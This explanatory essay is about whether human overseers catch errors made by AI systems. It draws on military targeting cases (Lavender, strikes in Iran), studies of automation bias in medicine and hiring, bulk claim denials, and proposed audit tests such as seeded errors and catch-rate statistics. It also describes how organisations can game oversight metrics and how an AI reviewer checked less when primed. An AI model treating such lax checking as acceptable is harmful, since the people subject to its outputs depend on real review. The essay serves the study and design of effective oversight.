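The most detailed allegations about this kind of review concern the Israeli military. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and that a sample check had found about 10% of its results wrong. They said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing a target, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

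The military acknowledged that Lavender exists but called it a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, quotes the military as saying that its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and that the reported figures are "baseless in fact". The time per target, the error rate and the weight that officers gave to the output remain serious and specific allegations.

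If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. Checking the target's sex would have found almost none of them, because it could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man the system had confused with a militant. To identify those men, the officers would have needed evidence about each person's identity and role, which takes much longer than 20 seconds to read.

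The Cove attributes the reported 20-second approvals to automation bias. Another possible explanation is that superiors wanted more targets than the officers had time to check. In that case, training the officers to resist automation bias would have changed little.

#### Iran in 2026

The United States used AI tools in its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, and its commanders say so openly. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, wrote that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI could turn processes that took hours or even days "into seconds". The campaign had struck 5,500 targets by about that date, according to the title of a video cited in CSET's *Beyond Targeting*.

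How much the software contributed to particular strikes is less certain. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's model Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That averages one attack every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer to check each target, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen some of the targets months earlier.

NOTUS also reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data labelled as a military facility, apparently because the data were out of date. Wondrasek cites an estimate that the strike on the school, in Minab, killed 120 children, and writes that the Pentagon announced an investigation. There is no public proof that AI proposed the school as a target, or that a slower review would have prevented the strike. If old data were the cause, an officer who checked the target against the same database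 would have found the same wrong label, and would have needed a separate source, such as a recent photograph of the playground, to discover the error.

*Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026) argues that humans stayed in the loop during the wider campaign and that their judgment remained central to targeting. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that targeting with AI may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Both could be right, since a person can make every final decision and still have too little time to make it well.

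### An Australian proposal for checkable review

The Cove's article starts from a scenario in which an Australian commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI at 2:47 in the morning. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 of them to give advice. Australian doctrine has no published procedure for this, so the commander invents one on the spot. The article proposes five draft procedures that units could try out before they need them:

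1. **Call and response.** The operator reads out the recommendation, the system's confidence score, the model's name and the origin of the data. The commander acknowledges each item aloud before authorising a strike.
2. **Bias flag.** Staff tag a recommendation if the training data are of unknown origin or come from a partner, or if the model has changed recently. The flag does not stop the strike but requires more documentation.
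3. **Second pair of eyes.** Above a set level of risk to civilians, or when the recommendation comes from a partner, a second person must also approve. The unit decides who that is and how much delay is acceptable.
4. **Legal script.** The legal officer asks five fixed questions, including whether the target is lawful "on the verification we hold, independent of the AI".
5. **After-action review.** The unit records the model, its confidence score, the evidence used and any flags. Higher headquarters collects these records and uses them to improve doctrine.

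The legal script's question about independent evidence is the most useful of these ideas, because a commander who has only the AI's output cannot honestly answer yes. It might have exposed the problem in the Tornado case, where the attackers had only a symbol and an unanswered query. But the script allows 30 seconds for five questions, or six seconds for each question and its answer, so it can work only if somebody has already gathered the evidence.

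Call and response is weaker because it shows only that the commander heard the confidence score, and hearing "0.94" may make the commander less inclined to doubt the recommendation. Wondrasek describes a proposal by Eli Talbert to hide the score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. The second approval has a similar weakness unless the second person examines the evidence before learning what the first one decided. The article leaves that choice to each unit.

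The after-action records would be more useful to an inspector than a list of approvals because they would show what evidence the commander had. But the article ties the records to strikes, so a unit that followed it literally would learn about the wrong recommendations its commanders approved but not the ones they refused. To calculate the share of wrong recommendations its commanders caught, the unit would also have to record every refusal and check afterwards whether it was right.

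## Evidence on whether human overseers catch errors

Most organisations that appoint an overseer never learn how many errors that person catches, because they don't know which outputs were wrong. Researchers avoid this problem by planting errors themselves.

### Radiologists and wrong ratings

In the best-known experiment of this sort, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they also saw a category that they believed an AI had suggested, although the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

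Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The very experienced group had only five people, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study. Radiologists may have caught slightly more errors than these figures show, since they could reject the wrong category and then pick another wrong one.

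The drop might be smaller or larger in a hospital. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that no patient's treatment depended on the ratings and that real products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. People who see fewer mistakes have less reason to be suspicious, so each wrong suggestion might do more damage in practice, though there would be fewer of them. The study also compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, not with unaided reading. Radiologists working alone might have scored below 80%, in which case part of the drop reflects the loss of good advice.

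*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals did significantly worse with wrong AI advice than at baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scans "unremarkable" 23% of the time, compared with 63% when they read the same scans alone. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both conditions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes similar effects in research on chest X-rays and pathology slides, including when researchers had told clinicians that the system was unreliable.

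The finding that wrong advice misleads professionals is therefore well replicated, at least in experiments. The extent to which experience protects them is less certain. Experience helped only partly with mammograms and apparently completely with aneurysms, and both studies had very few experts.

An AI can also mislead people by marking nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study is small, but the main danger with software that sorts brain scans or CVs is that people will overlook what it fails to flag.

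Automation bias may be less specific to machines than its name suggests. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This supports the AI Act's rule that two people must check a biometric match separately.

### Faulty advice from language models

Employers often propose training as the remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

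Doctors with the unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the effect, because every participant had taken it. But the effect was still large after 20 hours of training, which is probably much more than the parcel manager would get.

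Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a more careful way of working. They had 46 dermatology doctors each record answers to 16 questions before seeing an AI's answers and sources. The doctors then judged whether the sources supported the AI's answers and could change their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

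In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept the correct answer in 31 of them (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

A relevant-looking source may persuade a doctor to stop checking. That would undermine the American exemption for clinical software, which assumes that a doctor who can see the basis of a recommendation can review it independently. However, the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so difficult questions may have produced both plausible sources and hesitant doctors.

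Programmers who supervise AI agents can also leave errors uncorrected. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short programs each. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%.

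In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to resolve the hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the finished program at four or five out of five. An employer who asks overseers whether they feel in control will therefore learn very little. The time participants took was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so giving everyone five more minutes would not necessarily have closed the gap. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

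*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing finished outputs and should instead supervise agents while they work. This might reveal more errors, but it would also use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Professionals and a biased AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, which is one of the purposes of Article 14. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a summer 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality,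 and the rest had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among participants who used the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women among those who used the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

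Yet participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when an AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. The professionals often overrode the AI, but partly to favour people they already preferred, and its prejudice still influenced the overall result. Oversight can therefore be poor even when overrides are frequent.

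The researchers paid participants according to how well the chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by always following either AI, including the discriminatory one. Real employers may create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that oversight by individuals is not enough, and recommends monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

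Monitoring is necessary because some errors are almost invisible to a person who handles one case at a time. Preferring one man to one woman may be reasonable, and a pattern of favoring men appears only over many decisions. Some ordinary inaccuracies are also hard to detect case by case. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers who checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw the alerts one patient at a time could not have calculated either figure.

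### Approval in bulk

Workplace records rarely show which outputs were wrong, but they do show what people do with a real caseload.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the software scored demographic data and interview answers from 0 to 8 and used the total to determine what help a person could apply for. Clerks were supposed to make the final decision, but official figures showed that they changed fewer than one profile in 100. Jędrzej Niklas, who co-wrote a study of the system for the digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon, attributed this to clerks' lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and belief that the software was objective.

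The figure probably understates the clerks' influence. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that many clerks left the decision to the computer, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted. They could presumably do this through how they recorded the interview answers, without entering an override. This gave some people help they might not otherwise have received, but whether they got it depended on which clerk they met. Panoptykon wanted everyone to have a right of appeal.

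The American health insurer Cigna is a more extreme case. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that its doctors had refused to pay 300,000 claims in two months through a system called PXDX. According to internal spreadsheets, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, compared with the parcel manager's nine seconds. At that rate, all 300,000 refusals took 100 hours.

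The average may even be misleading, because it suggests that a doctor glanced at every claim. According to *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a summary in the trade publication Becker's, an algorithm completed the review and doctors then signed off on denials in groups. A former Cigna official told ProPublica that the team had thought the idea "might fall into a legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers had approved it.

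Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, which it could approve automatically if doctors submitted the correct diagnosis codes. Two members sued the company in California that July, and Cigna published a longer rebuttal a few days later.

This defence is partly reasonable. A doctor may have little to add if a claim has the wrong code, and the 1.2-second figure does not prove that any particular refusal was wrong. But Cigna's explanation is mainly about automatic approvals, while the complaint is about refusals. If a refusal needs no medical judgment, the purpose of the doctor's signature is also unclear.

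### Why oversight gets worse

A reliable system can make its overseers worse at catching errors, because they seldom see one. In a 2005 *Nature* study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people who looked for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. An overseer of software that is right 99% of the time is in a similar position. The Patriot crews had also learned to trust software that was usually right. One participant in interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

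Seeing an obvious mistake can make people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. In the programming experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The numbers are small, and overall participants did about equally well before and after their first obvious failure, so the result needs replication.

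*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which treats over-reliance on automation as a problem of how people divide their attention. People are particularly likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot else to think about. They also defer more when an output is harder to verify, so the cases that need the longest checks may be the least likely to get them.

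Overseers may also have good personal reasons to agree with the machine. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for the misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. In principle the risk is the same either way, but a manager usually has to explain an override and rarely an approval, so agreeing is less work. As one remedy, Sánchez supports having clinicians record why they accepted a recommendation as well as why they rejected one, and "the system recommended it" would not count as a reason.

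Finally, people can lose the skill they need to judge a machine's work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation." A machine takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle its failures, but people had stayed in practice by doing that routine work.

The most direct medical evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. The centres had introduced AI that helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The researchers looked only at examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

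That is a serious decline if the AI caused it. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and a different mix of patients or the time of year might explain some of the difference. Sánchez found no other study that measured this loss directly. The study measured how well doctors work without AI, not how well they catch its mistakes, although a doctor who finds fewer adenomas alone will probably also notice fewer that the AI has missed.

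### Where people and machines do better together

The strongest evidence for sharing work between humans and AI comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one that used AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk examinations to two, and also supported the radiologists' reading.

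Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading workload by 44%. Sánchez reports that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women surfaced between screenings with AI, compared with 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI group missed more cancers. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Two studies without random assignment also found increases in detection, of 17% and 18%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, so the evidence for the benefit does not come from a single trial.

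In the Swedish arrangement, unlike the parcel company's, the software decided how much human attention each case received, and every case received some. The trial shows that combining the AI with radiologists works, but not how often the radiologists corrected the AI. Some of the benefit may have come from the AI catching radiologists' mistakes.

AI also helped in two randomised trials of colonoscopy. In one, doctors detected an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In the other, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. So the technology that may have weakened the Polish doctors' skills helps doctors find more adenomas while they use it.

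Results for open-ended diagnosis are less encouraging. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that results depend on how easily a doctor can check the output. If software marks a spot on the bowel wall, the doctor can look again at once, but checking a diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for most of the results so far.

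Harm from wrong advice can be rare when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The researchers counted 12 readings in which a pathologist adopted an error that could have harmed the patient. Pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have been wrong in some of those readings without the AI's help. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that helped refer patients to specialists. Doctors' notes gave no sign that they had copied the chatbot's assessments. The doctors may have judged the assessments independently, or paid them little attention.

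### Judging first and other remedies

The most promising remedy is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 in an online experiment about healthier meals with 199 participants. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which may explain why software companies seldom offer them.

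ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, applied the idea to breast screening. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. Any case it scored above a fixed risk limit went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had noticed anything. This found more cancers than conventional double reading. It also protects against the failure in the eye-tracking study, because the radiologists cannot relax when the AI marks nothing.

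However, judging first does not always help. The dermatology doctors recorded their own answers first but still abandoned a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the AI's error. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors performed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). The order may therefore matter less for average accuracy than for how people handle the AI's mistakes.

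Explanations have a weaker record. After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the system's confidence and teaching users how it reasons. But in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, a biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. An explanation can make a wrong answer look better supported, much as the citations did.

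Feedback may be more useful. The programmers resolved 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first half of the experiment. After they saw how their programs had performed, they resolved 18 of 35. Practice could account for some of the improvement, because the experiment had no comparison group that went without feedback. Still, feedback takes little effort to give, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never received any.

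None of these remedies would help the parcel manager much without a shorter list.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green drew on such evidence in a 2022 article that examined 41 policies calling for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that relying on them to do so makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. An agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the official who has the final say, which lets the agency and the software's maker avoid questions about whether the agency should have used it at all.

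Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this justification before the agency could go ahead.

The Polish job centres fit Green's argument well. Officials could describe the software as advisory, although for many clerks it made the decision. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that oversight can be effective if organisations design it deliberately, evaluate it, and use technology, staff and procedures that suit the task. The Swedish screening trial supports this, at least for a well-defined task with measurable results. Most of the experiments, however, tested people in artificial conditions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying so heavily on artificial tasks, and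 this weakens Green's first objection somewhat.

Oversight rules can also expose a bad process. In the Amsterdam case, Uber had to account for its reviewers because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without real human involvement. If the law had allowed fully automated dismissals, the drivers would have had a weaker case and Uber would not have needed reviewers. A person can also help in ways other than catching errors, such as by listening to a courier who has been in hospital.

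These replies best defend rules that require evidence. They do little to defend rules that only promise a human will be in control, which worry Green most. Medical device law comes closest to what Green wants, because the makers of IDx-DR had to measure its errors before the FDA let it work without a clinician's reading.

### Elish's "moral crumple zone"

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can serve as a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the system and its makers, despite having had little control over what happened. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where investigators blamed the operators although an indicator light had wrongly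 shown that an open valve was closed.

In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine. That was too little time for anyone to take over. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

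Federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone for much of the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg. But they also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its operators and to guard against complacency, a predictable result of asking someone to watch a car drive itself for hours.

The best reply to Elish is that some personal responsibility makes overseers more careful. Dratsch suggested that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. If overseers were never held accountable, they would have even less reason to open the file. But accountability can only improve decisions that the overseer can influence. A manager who has an hour for 40 cases and ignores a letter from the hospital deserves some of the blame. If the manager has nine seconds per case and no access to the dispatcher's notes, most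 of the blame belongs to whoever set up the job that way.

The Platform Work Directive protects overseers who override a system, but it does not clearly protect those who miss an error because they had too much to review.

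## Tests that separate real oversight from rubber-stamping

A company that has to show its overseers are doing their job will probably start with the override rate, the share of outputs they change or reject. This rate is easy to calculate from the logs, but it is weak evidence on its own. Seven tests are more informative. They cover the overseer's authority, information and time, how many planted errors the overseer catches, whether the overseer's decisions are better than the system's alone, how quickly someone can stop the system, and whether the records include reasons.

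### Why the override rate is not enough

Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of its outputs. The overseer catches a share c of the wrong outputs and mistakenly overrides a share f of the correct ones. Then

override rate = e·c + (1 − e)·f.

If e = 5%, c = 20% and f = 1%, then in 1,000 outputs the overseer overrides, on average, 10 of the 50 wrong ones and 9.5 of the 950 correct ones. The override rate is therefore 1.95%. If every justified override leads to the right decision, 40 of the original errors remain and the overseer adds 9.5 new ones, so the total falls from 50 to 49.5.

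A program that reversed a random 1.95% of the outputs would have the same override rate but leave about 68 errors. The table compares these two with a careful overseer (c = 80%, f = 1%) and a merely suspicious one (c = 20%, f = 5%).

| Overseer | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| The overseer in the example | 10 | 9.5 | 1.95% | 49.5 |
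| Random overrides | about 1 | about 18.5 | 1.95% | about 68 |
| Careful | 40 | 9.5 | 4.95% | 19.5 |
| Suspicious | 10 | 47.5 | 5.75% | 87.5 |

The suspicious overseer has the highest override rate but leaves the most errors in place. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies signal detection theory to language models that oversee other models. The theory treats the ability to tell good work from bad separately from the readiness to reject. A training course that only makes people warier will lead them to reject more bad work (raising c) and more good work (raising f), and may do more harm than good.

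A very low override rate is still a reason to investigate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. A somewhat higher rate is harder to interpret. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system was wrong 5% of the time, the cases where officers overrode it could have included all of its errors or none.

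Companies can also inflate the override rate with trivial edits. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a format for recording work shared between people and AI agents. The format marks whether a reviewer only reworded an output or replaced the decision. An auditor should count only replaced decisions as overrides.

### Authority

Overseers have authority if they can change a result without being penalized for it. A job description is weak evidence of this. An auditor can learn more by tracking past overrides to see how many still stood a month later, who reversed the others, and why. The auditor can also compare the bonuses and appraisals of people who override often with those of colleagues who handle similar cases but rarely override.

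An employer fails this test if overseers need permission to refuse a proposal, if refused proposals keep returning to the list, or if a target discourages refusals. The EDPS reports that some local managers at the Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited changes to the software's profiles because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Its paper also describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and used income data to claim money back from welfare recipients. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and many processed notices without a proper review.

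A company could fake a good result by accepting many overrides that don't matter to it. The parcel company might let managers refuse any shift change but quietly reinstate the suspensions they reject, so an auditor should examine suspensions separately. Anonymous interviews are also useful, because overseers who expect a penalty for overriding a decision may never try, which leaves no reversals in the log.

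Sometimes the problem lies in the whole system rather than a single case. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes a question on whether operators can halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, "without risk of reprisal". The parcel manager can refuse 400 proposals one by one but cannot halt the system.

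### Information

An overseer needs evidence that does not come from the system. An auditor can test for this by collecting decisions that turned out to be wrong, such as those overturned on appeal, and checking whether anything on the overseer's screen could have revealed the mistake. If nothing on the screen could have done so in most of these cases, the company fails the test, however conscientious its overseers are. The courier's suspension would count against the parcel company because the dispatcher's notes were in another program.

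Two sources are not independent if both draw on the same database. The system's own explanation isn't independent evidence either, and it can make a reviewer's decisions less accurate. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received wrong recommendations with simple explanations.

The easiest way to cheat on a test of access to information is to attach every record to the case. If each case comes with 60 pages of records, the decisive note is technically available, but nobody will find it in nine seconds. Logs can record whether overseers opened a document, but not whether they read it.

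Appeals also miss some errors because some people never complain and some wrong outputs never reach an overseer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs the system sends to reviewers. The auditor should therefore also sample some decisions that nobody contested and some that no person saw. For the CV-ranking tool, these would include applications below the cutoff.

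### Time

The time test multiplies the number of cases by the minutes a proper review takes, then compares the result with the hours staff have. If each of the parcel manager's 400 cases needs six minutes, the list takes 40 hours, but the manager has only one hour. The company would need five people working a full eight-hour day, or a much shorter list. If only 20 of the 400 proposals were suspensions and the manager reviewed just those, two hours would be enough.

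The result depends on the assumed six minutes, and a company that wants to pass can assume one minute instead. A fairer method is to give several competent people a set of cases with known answers and measure how long they need to catch an acceptable share of the errors.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If an output contains an error and finding it takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

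1 − exp(−V/κ).

With κ = 5, a value that Lijo uses for illustration, a reviewer has a 70% chance of finding the error in six minutes and a 3% chance in nine seconds. Real errors vary more than this model allows, and some are impossible to find on the screen. But the model gives an idea of how much the chance of finding an error falls when an employer cuts review time.

Employers may not notice when oversight weakens, because careless reviewers look efficient. In one of Lijo's examples, an analyst spends 34 minutes checking an AI's draft and corrects two wrong figures, while another approves the same draft after six minutes. In an experiment, Lijo led an AI reviewer to expect only a tenth of the errors that the briefs contained. The reviewer then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The experiment does not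 show how people would react, but a company that tells its own overseers that its software is almost perfect should probably expect something similar.

People who have enough hours in total may not be able to concentrate for all of them. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes. The EDPS checklist includes questions about whether operators have a maximum workload per shift and whether they are free of other tasks while overseeing a system.

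Average review times can also mislead. A manager who spends one second on each of 390 cases and half an hour on each of the other ten averages 46 seconds per case. The median of one second describes the typical review much better. Even the median is unreliable if people leave files open while they answer emails.

### Catch rate on seeded errors

A seeded error is an output that a tester knows is wrong and places among real outputs to measure how often the overseer catches such errors. This is the most direct of the seven tests because it measures what most people assume an overseer does.

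*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgment in science, describes a practical way to make such errors. It starts from an answer that someone has verified independently, changes one detail, and keeps the original for comparison. The parcel company could take a justified suspension and add a dispatcher's note that the courier had called from hospital. The proposed suspension would then be wrong, and a manager could discover this by finding the note.

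The protocol also compares reviewers given neutral instructions with reviewers told to audit, which can help identify the cause of a poor result. If managers catch 80% of the errors when told to look for them but only 10% with neutral instructions, they have the necessary skill, and more training will probably not help much.

As in a usability test, the size of the sample matters. If an overseer catches none of k seeded errors, the highest catch rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

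1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k.

If an overseer misses all 60 seeded errors, the true catch rate is probably below 4.9%. If the test has only ten errors and the overseer misses them all, the limit rises to 26%, so the overseer might still catch a quarter of errors in the long run. If the overseer catches 48 of 60, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 89%. These calculations assume that the seeded errors are a fair sample of the errors that matter and that catching one does not affect the chance of catching the next.

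The test also needs outputs that are known to be correct, because an overseer who rejects everything will catch every error. To conclude that f, the share of correct outputs the overseer overrides, is probably below 1%, a company needs about 300 correct outputs with no overrides. No single catch rate works as a pass mark for every job, but an overseer whose catch rate is no higher than f fails in any job, because they are no more likely to reject a wrong output than a correct one.

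A company can make the test too easy by planting absurd errors, reusing the same errors until everyone recognises them, warning staff in advance, or running the test on a quiet day with its best reviewer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping test cases secret and rotating them.

### How airports test with fake threats

Airports have long used seeded errors to test screeners. In 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns and other weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the system tells them whether the item is fake. Real bombs are so rare that, without these tests, a screener could work for years without anyone knowing whether they would notice one.

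The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets detailed rules for airports that use this method. Screeners must not receive a warning before a fake image appears. The system must give them feedback and store each person's results for at least 12 months. If it shows a prerecorded image of an entire bag, the same screener should not see that image again within 12 months. The authorities must regularly check that the images are realistic. At airports where software clears simple bags without a screener, the software must not clear the fake threats. The United Kingdom's Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists images approved for British equipment.

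The best evidence on how well this works comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system put a fake threat into 2.9% of bag images.

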